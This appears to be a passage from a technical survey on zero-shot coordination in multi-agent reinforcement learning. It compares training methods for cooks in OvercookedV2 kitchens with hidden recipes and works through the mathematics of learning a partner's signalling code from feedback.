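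Agents make mistakes while they are still exploring, but they probably learn the wrong lesson from them. If B delivers the wrong soup by accident, A's code has not changed, so B should keep interpreting the markers the same way or it will misread the next one. Self-play may therefore train agents to ignore wrong deliveries, which they would need as evidence when working with a stranger.

State augmentation, which the researchers had also used on the original Overcooked, changes only the starting states of self-play episodes. These states come from games between agents from different training runs, so an agent may find a marker that an agent from another run left on an unfamiliar counter. However, it still plays with its usual partner, which still uses their usual code. The agent can therefore learn to continue from an unusual position without ever having to work out what a different partner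 means.

The cross-play scores fit this account. They rose by 26 points in the Simple kitchen and 18 in the Wide one but stayed below zero. In the Wide kitchen, self-play scores also fell from 194 to 137 and varied much more between runs, so some of the training probably went badly.

### Other-play and the choice of what to relabel

Other-play shuffles each partner's labels during training. Let $\Phi$ be the set of the task's symmetries, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the policy that results from applying the relabelling $\phi$ to the observations and actions of $\pi$. The objective is

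$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi^1, \phi^2 \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\phi^1(\pi^1), \phi^2(\pi^2)\right)\right].$$

The training program draws $\phi^1$ and $\phi^2$ independently for each episode. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues relabelled only the recipe ingredients. With two ingredients, only one cook's labels are swapped in half of the episodes, and the pair then behaves as if A and B had opposite codes.

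Other-play should reward adaptation. In the simplified game, when a partner is equally likely to use either of two opposite codes, a cook with a fixed reading averages zero over eight dishes, while one that learns from the first result averages 140. Applying these figures to other-play is an inference, and the results from trained agents did not support it. In the Simple kitchen, the agents averaged 121 points with their own partners and −3 with others.

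One possible reason is that swapping the ingredients doesn't move the markers. Suppose the cooks from one run signal with the top and bottom counters, while those from another put a marker on the middle counter for one soup and use no marker for the other. Each B may have learned to work out which of its two familiar patterns means onion soup. It would still be unable to interpret the signals of a partner whose patterns it has never seen.

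A result from another kitchen supports this explanation. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents in Demo Cook Simple with the same ingredient swap, but centred each agent's view on itself instead of fixing it to the map. The cross-play score was 117, compared with 47 in the original experiment. With the fixed view, their agents had also developed conventions tied to particular positions, which the ingredient swap did not disrupt.

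The adaptive policy may also be hard to reach by small steps. In self-play, if A slightly favours the top counter for onion soup, B immediately scores more by leaning the same way. In other-play, the same lean gains points in half of the episodes and loses them in the rest. It helps only if B also remembers how earlier markers turned out, and B has no reason to remember them until A signals consistently. Training could also settle on a simpler policy, in which B follows a fixed code and stops delivering after a wrong first dish. This policy averages 70 points, half as many as adapting, but may be easier to learn. We can't tell from the published scores which of these explanations is right.

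Designers could go further by relabeling the signals, so that any of the 56 codes in the Simple kitchen might occur in an episode. B could then no longer rely on two familiar patterns. In principle, one result would still be enough for B to learn the code, because once B knows what one pattern means, any other pattern must stand for the other soup. In the simplified game, adapting would again average 140 points, while a fixed reading would average zero. Gessler and colleagues did not test this, so it too is an inference.

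Such training would not strictly be other-play, because most of these relabellings are not symmetries of the kitchen. The top and bottom counters on A's side are interchangeable, but the middle one is in a different position, and leaving a counter empty takes no work. The designer would be scrambling the channel on purpose, as Cope and Schoots did with their teacher and student. Separate runs could still settle on different rules for which cook adapts, the problem that Treutlein and colleagues tried to solve by tie-breaking.

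### Training against a population

Fictitious co-play exposes an agent to other codes directly. The researchers first train several self-play pairs and keep copies from earlier stages of their training. They then train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this population $\mathcal{P}$:

$$J_{\mathrm{FCP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right].$$

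If the population contains opposite codes in equal numbers, the calculation is the same as for other-play, and an agent that learns its partner's code should do much better than one that doesn't. Fictitious co-play had the best cross-play score of Gessler and colleagues' four methods in both test-time kitchens. But 23 points is little more than one correct dish, and its self-play scores were much lower than those of the other three methods.

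Gessler and colleagues suggest that their population was too small. They also point out that an agent trained only with the population may find a copy of itself an unfamiliar partner. This could greatly affect adaptation. Cook B trains with partners whose codes are fixed, so it can learn to follow them. Cook A trains with partners whose readings are fixed, so it can learn to change its markers until they work. If the two then meet, each may change in response to the same mistake, and neither has practised with a partner that also adapts.

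MEP, short for Maximum Entropy Population-based training, tries to make the population more varied. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give its objective for the partners as

$$J_{\mathrm{MEP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \beta H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the partners' policies. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly that average spreads probability over actions, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

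The bonus is the same whether the A cooks use a variety of codes or behave randomly. Suppose half of the A cooks ask for onion soup with the top counter and half with the bottom one. On average the two counters are equally likely, just as if every A cook placed its markers at random. Only the first population could teach a B cook to learn codes, so the task reward has to favour that population because the bonus does not.

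GAMMA, or Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation, fits a generative model to records of play. Each point in the model's latent space represents a style of partner, and the new agent trains with partners sampled from that space. Sampling can supply many more partners than the records contain, but a sampled partner is useful here only if it uses the same code for the whole episode.

MEP and GAMMA agents score almost the same in self-play and cross-play in the test-time kitchens because they deliver almost nothing with either kind of partner. Self-play agents, by contrast, cook well but misread each other. MEP and GAMMA agents can cook in other kitchens, since Kang and colleagues report cross-play averages of about 142 for both methods in Coordination Ring, an original Overcooked layout with no hidden recipe. In the test-time kitchens, an agent whose partners use conflicting codes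 loses points for wrong dishes whichever fixed reading it adopts. It can easily avoid this loss by delivering nothing, which would produce scores near zero.

Kang and colleagues also tested population methods in a game where nothing is hidden. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four goals, one each, which they can divide in 24 ways. An agent can watch its partners and take the goal that is left, but most training methods produced agents that kept to their own division. Fictitious co-play agents averaged 987 points in self-play and 236 in cross-play. MEP agents averaged 960 and 128, and GAMMA agents about 943 and 146.

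Their own method, State-Blocked Coordination, nearly closed this gap, with 982 points in self-play and 957 in cross-play. It trains partners that lose points for coming near certain states, which forces them to divide the goals or plan their routes differently. The main agent then trains with these partners and with copies of itself. The networks in this game had no memory, so the agents must have been responding to what they could see at that moment. The result shows that suitable partners can teach an agent to respond to other conventions when these are visible in the partners' movements. The researchers did not test the method in kitchens with a hidden recipe, where B has to compare markers with results over time.

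### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning trains agents not to read conventions into their partner's behaviour. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random. The agent learns a new policy $\pi_1$ assuming that everyone followed $\pi_0$ in the past and will follow $\pi_1$ from now on.

For cook B, this makes the markers meaningless. If A placed its markers at random, a marker on the top counter would be equally likely for either order, so

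$$P(\text{onion} \mid \text{top}) = \frac{P(\text{top} \mid \text{onion}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{P(\text{top})} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Even if the top counter has gone with onion soup five times in a row, B must treat this as a coincidence, because a partner who acts at random has no code to discover. A in turn gains nothing by signalling to a cook who ignores markers. Researchers often repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the new reference, but $\pi_1$ doesn't signal either.

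Gessler and colleagues did not run off-belief learning in the test-time kitchens, but they predicted it would struggle there because the kitchens offer no grounded way to communicate. The argument above leads to the same prediction about codes. Off-belief learning might still learn to try one soup and then the other, since a failed delivery reveals the order whatever the partner was doing. If so, it would do better with strangers than any method in the table, without forming a protocol.

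The method also takes a lot of computing time, which makes this harder for others to test. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) reports that one six-level run for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 40 hours for ordinary training.

### High-entropy training

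Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary self-play can produce compatible agents in some games if the agents act much more randomly during training. Each training step follows the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi) + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \sum_t \gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\right],$$

where the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of randomness against reward. After training, the agents always take their most probable action, so they no longer pay for the randomness.

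The paper proves that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for $\alpha$ above which training ends at the same policy from any starting point. That policy is symmetry-equivariant, meaning it treats equivalent options alike. The proof applies to exact, continuous training of a policy stored as a table. An earlier version also covered noisy training in discrete steps, but the researchers found a mistake and now state that result as a conjecture.

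In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, two-player agents with a coefficient of 0.01 averaged 24.51 points in self-play but only 15.45 in cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.05, they averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, beating the previous cross-play record of 24.30. Agents without memory needed far larger coefficients to become compatible.

In principle, an equivariant policy can still form a protocol by using the history to break ties, as the players in Haller and Crawford's model do. But the agent must then stick to its choice. If A departs from its code on a share $\varepsilon$ of the dishes, a B who knows the code earns only $20(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ points per dish, which is 4 points at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. A strong enough push towards randomness could therefore remove most of the reward for learning a code before either cook starts learning one.

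Forkel and colleagues show a similar failure in the Cat-Dog game. When revealing the animal deducts 3 points, high-entropy training finds the best equivariant policy, in which Alice reveals it and the pair earns 7 points. When revealing deducts 8, that policy would still earn 2 points, but Alice learns to end the game for 1 point because she can't count on Bob to guess correctly. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents had become too random to learn the game. The paper's Overcooked experiments used the original layouts, so they don't show how well the method would work in the test-time kitchens.

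### Giving the partners something to coordinate on

Benintendi and colleagues argue that methods of this kind remove one source of failure but don't give agents a way to coordinate. An agent that no longer prefers the green card still has to pick a card, and it has no information about which one its partner will pick.

The Card Alignment Game illustrates this. Two agents see the same five cards, but in different orders and colours. They spend seven steps pointing at cards, then each privately chooses one, and they score 1 point if their choices match. Ordinary self-play agents matched every time with their own partners and one time in five with others, which is the chance rate. Other-play agents did no better than chance with either, and high-entropy training did not raise scores with other partners above chance at any coefficient tested.

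The paper's own method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), adds a signal inspired by how people follow each other's gaze. Each agent's network produces a map of the parts of the scene it weights most heavily. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into the agent's own view. An extra training term rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE agents averaged 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play over 48 training runs. Without the shared maps, the extra term or the relabelling from other-play, cross-play scores fell to chance.

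The experiment is weaker evidence against other-play than it appears. In the paper's description of the game, an agent observes the cards and whether it is time to choose, but the description doesn't mention the agent seeing where its partner is pointing. If agents couldn't see each other pointing, the seven steps gave the other-play agents no shared history, and no training method could have raised their cross-play scores above chance.

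If the agents had been able to see each other's choices, they would have been playing the five-lever game with seven rounds of practice. The loop-avoidance rule would guarantee a match by the third round, and the players could then repeat that choice. The rule treats all the cards alike at the start, so it would earn full reward under other-play. Benintendi and colleagues are right that partners need something in the episode to coordinate on, but a visible record of each other's choices can be enough.

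MATE instead adds a channel that gives partners access to each other's attention, and both need compatible networks to use it. Strangers in the test-time kitchens have no such access. The only OvercookedV2 layout in the paper is Demo Cook Simple, where the ingredients reveal the recipe. MATE averaged 132 points in cross-play there, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for high-entropy training.

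### Can training make up for a missing channel?

Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Position*. Cooperative agents often train with access to the whole state of the task but later act only on their own observations. If conditions then change in a way no agent can see, the team cannot realign. Lee and colleagues call this the recoverability gap and say that more training cannot close it, because training cannot add a channel that doesn't exist during execution.

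The paper proposes a coordinator that stays with the team. It observes the overall state $s$ and, every $k$ steps, sends each agent $i$ a signal $z^i$, such as a goal or a role. The agent chooses its own actions through a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i, z^i)$, which depends on its observation and the latest signal. Reducing $k$ lets the team respond faster to changes but makes it more dependent on the coordinator. The method is meant for teams with a single operator who already monitors everything, as in a warehouse, and the paper explicitly does not address zero-shot coordination.

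One of its examples is nevertheless close to the problems strangers face. $N$ identical agents each choose one of $N$ lanes. An agent alone in its lane gains a point, and agents that share a lane lose points. If they can't tell themselves apart and must choose at the same moment, they can only choose at random, and each collides with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1}.$$

The collision rate is 58 percent for four agents and approaches 63 percent as the team grows. A coordinator that assigns the lanes prevents every collision. Lee and colleagues accept that numbering the agents in advance would also solve this version of the task.

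The agents could also spread into separate lanes if they played repeatedly and saw where the others went. If any agent alone in its lane stays there and the rest choose at random among the remaining lanes, four agents take about 3.1 rounds on average to separate. Kang and colleagues' grid game poses a similar problem with four agents and four goals, and their trained agents solved it with strangers and without a coordinator.

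Lee and colleagues' second example is harder to solve this way. Each of four agents has a correct lane, the assignment changes every 25 steps, and only the coordinator can see it. Numbering the agents doesn't help, because a fixed assignment soon goes out of date. Whether the agents can find their new lanes depends on the feedback they get. If each agent could tell after every step whether its own lane was right, it could find the correct one within four steps by trying each in turn. If the agents saw nothing that depended on the assignment, no policy could work it out. Lee and colleagues concede that decentralised policies may be enough where local observations reveal the relevant state of the team.

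The claim is therefore correct about information that never reaches the agents, but a partner's visible actions and the results of past choices are also channels. The test-time kitchens provide both, so training only has to teach the cooks to use them.

Adding a coordinator would not remove strangers' need to agree on a protocol either. In Lee and colleagues' main design, the agents first learn a behaviour for each signal, and the coordinator then learns which signals to send to those particular agents. A newcomer from another designer would not have learned what the signals mean. The kitchen tasks also don't require a coordinator, since programs written by language models coordinate well in them with the same limits on what each cook can see.

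## Learning a partner's code from feedback

If cook A keeps one code for the whole episode, cook B can learn it from the results of its own deliveries. Standard training did not reliably teach B to do this, but the procedure itself is simple:

1. List the codes that A might be using and give each a probability.
2. When a signal appears, remember it and make the soup that it most probably stands for.
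3. After the delivery, match the result to the signal that led to it.
4. Raise the probability of the codes that predicted this result and lower the others.
5. Follow the likeliest code from then on.
6. Keep checking the results in case A changes its code.

The list in step 1 has two codes in the simplified game and 17 hypotheses in one of the kitchen programs written by language models.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong in the test-time kitchens. Cooking takes many steps, and the order changes after a correct delivery, so A may rearrange its markers just as B learns that the dish was right. B should attribute the result to the markers it saw when it chose the ingredients. If B attributes it to the new markers instead, it will learn the code backwards whenever the next order is for the other soup, which happens half the time.

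### Updating beliefs when feedback is unreliable

Bayes' rule gives the exact update for step 4. Let $c$ be a code, $s$ the signal B saw, $r$ the soup it delivered and $f$ the report on the delivery. Then

$$P(c \mid s, r, f) = \frac{P(f \mid c, s, r)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(f \mid c', s, r)\,P(c')},$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the code before the delivery. The signal alone does not change this probability, because both codes produce each signal equally often when the two soups are equally common.

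Suppose the delivery indicator is wrong 10 percent of the time and B cannot see the score. Signal $x$ means onion under code 1 and broccoli under code 2, and B starts by giving each code a probability of 50 percent. B sees $x$ and delivers onion soup, and the indicator reports a mistake. If A uses code 1, the soup was right and this report had a 10 percent chance of appearing. If A uses code 2, the soup was wrong and the report had a 90 percent chance. So

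$$P(\text{code 2} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

B now switches to code 2. The probability of code 2 rises to 98.8 percent if the indicator reports success on the next dish, and falls back to 50 percent if it reports another mistake. In general, the odds in favour of code 2 are $9^d$ to 1, where $d$ is the number of reports that favour code 2 minus the number that favour code 1.

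With two codes, B learns the same amount from either soup, because the codes always make opposite predictions. B therefore never has to give up points to gain information, and should follow the more likely code. Over eight dishes, each with a new order, this strategy earns about 129 points on average, compared with 140 when the indicator is always right. A cook who relies only on the latest report averages 112.

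Counting every report makes B slow to notice if A changes its code. After six reports in favour of one code, B would need seven against it before it switched. B can avoid this by assuming that A changes codes between dishes with a small probability $h$. If $p$ is the probability of code 2 after one dish, B then starts the next dish with

$$p' = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p).$$

With $h = 0.05$, B's confidence levels off at about 99 percent, however many reports agree. One contrary report lowers it to 65 percent and a second in a row lowers it to 16 percent, so B switches only after the second.

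### When learning pays

Learning a code may involve mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if the partners play for long enough. Suppose a kitchen has both a delivery indicator and a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. (The OvercookedV2 kitchens with a button leave the indicator off.) If A presses the button for every order, $K$ deliveries earn $15K$ points. If B instead guesses the first dish and learns the code from the result, the average total is $20(K-1)$, as in the simplified game. The two totals are equal at $K = 4$, and each later delivery puts learning another 5 points ahead.

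This calculation assumes that A keeps its code, that the two codes are equally likely, and that B sees a reliable result before it chooses the next soup. $K$ includes wrong dishes, since they take time to cook too. If B can guess the code correctly with probability $p$ because one code seems natural, the break-even point falls to $8(1-p)$ deliveries. With $p = 0.9$, that is 0.8 deliveries, so learning is better from the first dish.

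Late results raise the break-even point. If B delivers $d$ more dishes before it sees the result of the first, it has to guess $d + 1$ times. Each guess earns zero on average, so the total is $20(K - d - 1)$ and the break-even point is $4(d+1)$.

Having more signals doesn't necessarily make the code harder to learn. The Simple test-time kitchen has eight marker patterns, but if A uses only one pattern for each soup, B still learns the whole code from one result. If A uses several patterns for the same soup, B may have to guess the meaning of each one separately. With $g$ such guesses, the break-even point is $4g$.

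The difference is larger with more recipes, because a wrong dish no longer reveals the whole code. With three recipes, three signals and a new order for each dish, a cook who always follows the most likely meaning of each signal makes 1.5 wrong dishes on average while learning. Each wrong dish leaves the pair 40 points behind a pair that already shares a code, so the expected total is about $20K - 60$.

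| Conditions | Break-even point (deliveries) |
|---|---|
| Two recipes, immediate and reliable results | 4 |
| Two recipes, reports wrong 10 percent of the time | Just over 6 |
| Two recipes, each result one dish late | 8 |
| Three recipes, immediate and reliable results | About 12 |

Pairs trained together deliver about seven dishes per episode in the Simple kitchen. Over seven dishes with two recipes, learning from feedback earns 120 points, while using the button earns 105. With three recipes, learning earns only about 80.

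As in the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the pair can do better than either method by using the button once to teach the code. This earns $20K - 5$ points, always 15 more than learning the code from a guess.

### Trying protocols until one works

The same approach can work with far larger sets of candidates. In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They studied a weak computer that needs problems solved by a powerful one whose language it doesn't know. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the work to goals of any kind.

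Their theory has a user with a goal, a server who can help, and an environment in which the user succeeds or fails. A server is helpful if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it. The user doesn't know which helpful server it has, so it needs a test, called sensing, that it can apply to its own observations to tell whether it is making progress.

In one example, one printer prints each bit it receives and another prints the opposite bit. Without feedback, no user strategy works with both. If the user gets feedback from the environment on whether the last bit was printed correctly, it can start with the code for the first printer and switch codes after a failure. Similarly, in the kitchen, A would change its markers to suit a B whose interpretation of them is fixed.

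The general theorem applies to goals that tolerate a finite number of failures in an endless series of attempts. It starts with a class of servers and a list of user strategies, which may be infinite as long as a program can produce it item by item. For every server in the class, the list must contain a strategy with a test that meets these conditions:

- **Viability:** when the user follows this strategy with this server, the test gives only positive results after a bounded time.
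- **Safety:** if the strategy fails with any server in the class, the test keeps giving negative results.
- **Computability:** a program can work out which test and which time bound belong to each strategy.

If these conditions hold, a single user strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class. Goldreich and colleagues prove this with a user that follows each strategy on the list in turn. The user allows time for the effects of earlier mistakes to pass, then moves on at the next negative result. Safety ensures that it never stays with a strategy that fails, and viability ensures that it stays with one that works. The theorem also covers tests that meet the viability condition only with probability two thirds, but the user must then return to each strategy repeatedly.

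There must also be a strategy that works from whatever state the earlier attempts have left. This condition rules out a partner who permanently falls back on a safe routine after one mistake, like Bob in Loftin and Oliehoek's example.

The cost depends on how far down the list the right strategy comes. Goldreich and colleagues prove a bound on the errors when the tests also detect failures within a set time. If the tests are perfect and share the same bound $B$, a user whose working strategy is number $i$ on the list makes at most

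$$2B + 4(i-1)B$$

errors on average. For two codes and immediate results, this allows six errors, although one is enough. The bound grows in proportion to $i$, so the user should put the likeliest protocols first.

In general, no method can do much better. Suppose every server ignores messages that don't begin with its password, and the user can't achieve the goal alone. The user learns almost nothing about the right password from each wrong one, so in the simplest version of the problem, any user will make at least 256 errors on average for at least one ten-bit password.

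Codes for soups have more structure. Four recipes and four signals allow 24 codes, and when a cook makes the wrong dish, that rules out all six codes that match the signal to that dish. A cook who updates beliefs about every code after each dish learns faster than one who tries whole codes in turn and discards only the one that failed.

Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, show when such structure helps. In the goals they consider, the user receives a message, sends a reply and immediately learns whether it was right. Finding a strategy that works with every server is then equivalent to online learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of predictions and tries to limit its total mistakes. Efficient learning algorithms exist for some simple classes of strategies, so with these the user can avoid working through the whole list.

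Learning can still be slow when there are many possible replies and the feedback shows only whether a reply was right. If any reply could be the right answer to any message, some server will cause the learner to make at least half as many errors as there are possible replies. In one example, the messages and replies are strings of $n$ bits, and the correct rule is a linear transformation. With ten bits, right-or-wrong feedback can lead to at least 512 errors. If the feedback also identifies one wrong bit in each failed reply, the learner can learn the rule with at most $n^2 = 100$ errors.

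A user can also find a working strategy quickly if its expectations are similar to those of the server's designer, who has typical users in mind. Juba and Sudan (2010) developed this approach in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*. Juba and Vempala prove that no user can be efficient with a whole class of servers without some shared expectation of this kind, at least when failed attempts look the same with every server.

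Feedback is unnecessary if wrong attempts do no harm. Goldreich and colleagues describe goals in which a session succeeds as long as the right message arrives at some point, regardless of what else arrives. The user can then try more protocols in each new session without knowing which one worked. Similarly, in a kitchen without penalties for wrong dishes, B could keep delivering both soups.

### Training agents to learn a code

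Cope and Schoots tried to train this skill directly with their teacher and student, using three numbers and five symbols. The teacher can first show its code, in what they call the protocol-establishment phase. The final message and guess make up the utilisation phase. Six ordinary training runs all produced perfect scores in self-play, but students paired with teachers from other runs were right only 39 percent of the time, close to the chance rate of one in three.

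Their first remedy, channel permutation, is the random relabelling of symbols described earlier. The second, message mutation, replaces some of the teacher's symbols during the first phase with others the teacher has not used yet. If the teacher's symbol for 2 changes on its way to the student, the teacher has to notice the replacement and use the new symbol if the last number is 2. Mutation therefore requires both agents to adapt. It also needs extra training terms that reward the agents for following the code from the first phase, because the ordinary reward depends only on the final answer.

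To check whether agents relied on a code learned in training, Cope and Schoots replaced the teacher with a program that used a new random code in every episode, then measured how well the student followed it. To test teachers, they had the program run the first phase and the trained teacher send only the final symbol. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent followed the new code perfectly.

| Training | Student follows new code | Teacher follows new code | Correct with strangers |
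|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| Permutation of all five symbols | 1.00 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Mutation of 30% of symbols | 0.97 | 0.85 | 98% |
| Mutation of every symbol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49% |

Under permutation, students learned to pick up any code, but teachers kept to their own. This was enough for near-perfect scores with strangers. When mutation replaced every symbol, both agents learned to follow a new code, but the teacher never learned to create one. During training, the channel had always supplied a different symbol for each number. Without that help, the teacher often used the same symbol for several numbers.

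A fixed convention can be hard to recognise when using it resembles learning a new code. With the extra training terms but no randomisation, some teachers sent the same sequence of symbols in every episode, whatever order the numbers came in. Each symbol then stood for a position, such as "the number we saw first", so the student had to remember the episode to understand the last symbol. The sequence was still a convention from training, and these pairs also failed with strangers.

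The experiment is good evidence that training can teach an agent to read unfamiliar codes, but its task is easier than B's. The student sees each number next to its symbol, much as B would if A pressed the button while putting down a marker. In the test-time kitchens, B has to deliver a soup to find out what a marker meant.

### Choosing among known kinds of partner

An agent can also adapt by recognising that its partner resembles one from training. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) train a pool of partners and group them by how well they play together. The similarity of two pairs is their cross-play score divided by the average of their two self-play scores. In the simplified soup game, two pairs with the same code would have a similarity of 1, and two with opposite codes −1. The researchers then train a specialist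 agent for each group and a network that predicts what partners in that group intend to do next, such as fetching an onion. Another network makes the same predictions for partners in general. During play, the agent compares the general predictions with those for each group and uses the specialist for the closest match. It starts with a random specialist because it has no history yet.

Ni and colleagues introduce the method with a game that does require learning a code during play. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass and score 0. He then sees the number. As the pool of training partners grew, the selection method did increasingly better than a single agent trained with the whole pool.

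However, the method selects from responses it already has. Four numbers and four actions allow 24 codes, and if ten training partners each used a random code, the pool would contain a new partner's code only 35 percent of the time. Bob could handle any of these codes without training partners by keeping a table of what each action meant. If he passes until he has seen an action's meaning or can work it out by elimination, he earns about 13 of the 16 possible points.

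The main tests used seven ordinary Overcooked layouts, in which no cook has a secret recipe to communicate. The selection method matched or beat the single agent in six layouts when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. These results show that recognising a partner's style helps with dividing the work, but the tests didn't measure whether the method can learn an unfamiliar code.

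Jing, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, use a language model instead of a pool of known partners. The model predicts the partner's next action from examples recorded during play, and the agent simulates possible futures before choosing its own action. They also tested the method on ordinary Overcooked. In a test-time kitchen, B would have to infer the hidden order as well as predict A's movements.

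### Adapting from earlier episodes

Coordination Transformers adapt to a partner without first assigning it to a group. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 partners with hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes, and trained a best response to each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the best response's next action from up to five past episodes and the current situation. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through the history it receives as input.

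The researchers tested CooT with partners not used in its training, for 50 episodes each. Across five Overcooked layouts, it averaged 68.8 points per episode, compared with 56.3 for the next-best method, which retrained its network during the test. CooT's advantage was largest in a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes, where it averaged 46 points and the best alternative averaged 30. In a layout where the cooks could work mostly apart, it averaged 129, slightly below the best score of 134.

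CooT improved during roughly the first 15 episodes with a partner. When the researchers suddenly swapped in a partner with different preferences, CooT took one to six episodes to recover. Giving it more than five past episodes lowered its scores, probably because older episodes no longer matched the current play. A cook who counts every old report about a partner's code similarly relies on reports that may no longer apply.

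Wang and colleagues show that an agent can respond to individual partners it has never met, if their preferences come from the same family as those in training. They did not test whether it can learn a new code. The agent sees the state of the kitchen, so it doesn't depend on a partner's signals to learn the order. It also starts with an empty record and adds each episode only after it ends, whereas B has to learn A's code within the first episode. The design might allow this if the network received each delivery and its result as they happened, but it would also need training partners with many different codes.

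The researchers also had 36 people play eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points and the next-best agent averaged 53. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. People can adjust to an agent while it adjusts to them, so these scores don't show how much of the adapting CooT did.

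## When both partners adapt at once

Most of these methods let one partner learn while the other stays the same. But if both cooks were built to work with strangers, both will try to learn, and this can keep them from ever agreeing on a code.

Suppose the cooks' codes clash in the simplified soup game, and each cook switches to the other's code after the first wrong dish. Each has adapted correctly to what the other was doing, but their codes still clash, so the second dish is wrong too.

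### The chance of repair

Let $p$ be the probability that A changes its code after a wrong dish, and $q$ the probability that B changes its reading. If they decide independently, the mismatch ends only when exactly one of them changes, which has probability

$$r = p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

A mismatched pair makes $1/r$ wrong dishes on average before its codes match, counting the first one.

| A changes after a mistake | B changes after a mistake | Chance of repair | Average number of wrong dishes |
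|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 0 | No end |
| Never | Never | 0 | No end |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 18% | 5.6 |
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 18% | 5.6 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 50% | 2 |
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 82% | 1.2 |
| Never | Always | 100% | 1 |

Two cooks who nearly always change what they do perform exactly as badly as two who hardly ever change. A pair does much better when one cook nearly always changes and the other hardly ever does.

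### Learners who treat each other as fixed

More careful learning doesn't remove the problem. Suppose both cooks follow the rule of the earlier cook, whose delivery indicator is wrong 10 percent of the time and who allows a 5 percent chance that its partner changes codes between dishes. They start undecided, with clashing codes. After the first reported mistake, each is 90 percent sure which code its partner uses, and switches to it. After the second, each is 59 percent sure that its partner uses the other code, and switches back. As long as the indicator reports their mistakes, they switch after every dish. They still clash after a false report, because both see the same indicator and change their beliefs by the same amount.

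Both cooks change codes in response to the same mistake, but each cook's model wrongly treats the partner's change as a rare random event. A cook could stop switching after several failed switches in a row, but a partner with the same rule would stop at the same moment.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for robots that work with people. A robot that treats a person as fixed may cause the person to change again, and the pair can oscillate or drift without settling. The paper studies this in a version of Overcooked with three salads, played for five episodes in a row. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so both cooks must choose the same salad.

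Five existing agent designs, trained with partners who always made the same salad, succeeded about 95 percent of the time with partners of that kind but only 35 to 56 percent of the time with partners who adapted. The adaptive partners had also trained with fixed partners, and had learned to wait until the other cook's choice was clear. Two agents trained this way may each wait for the other, and Biswas and colleagues report deadlocks. Adaptive agents trained together succeeded every time with their own partners but only 19 percent of the time with others.

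NestRL trains agents in levels. Level-0 agents follow fixed, hand-written policies. Level-1 agents learn to work with them, and a level-2 agent then learns to work with level-1 agents whose policies no longer change. Because its partners wait, the level-2 agent learns to go first. It committed to a salad before its partner in about 80 percent of episodes, and it succeeded 82 percent of the time with adaptive partners it had not trained with. Training the five other designs the same way raised their success rates to between 68 and 92 percent.

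In a study with 25 people, pairs that included the NestRL agent delivered a dish in 80 percent of episodes, compared with 52 percent for the strongest competing agent. Success with NestRL also rose over the five episodes of a round, while success with the other agent stayed flat.

The tests with artificial partners favour NestRL somewhat, since those partners had learned to follow and NestRL had learned to lead. Two level-2 agents might both try to lead. The study with people is better evidence, because nobody had trained the participants to follow.

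NestRL would need changes before it could work in the test-time kitchens. Biswas and colleagues leave tasks with private information to future work, and they designed the training to keep arbitrary signals from developing, but the cooks in these kitchens need such signals. A designer could start with level-0 A cooks that use many different fixed codes. Level-1 B cooks would then have a reason to learn codes during play, and a level-2 A cook would have a reason to keep its code while B learned it.

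### What two adapting partners need

Two cooks who both adapt need a way to decide which of them changes, and they need to keep a code that works. They must also tolerate an occasional accident and recognise when the other is correcting them.

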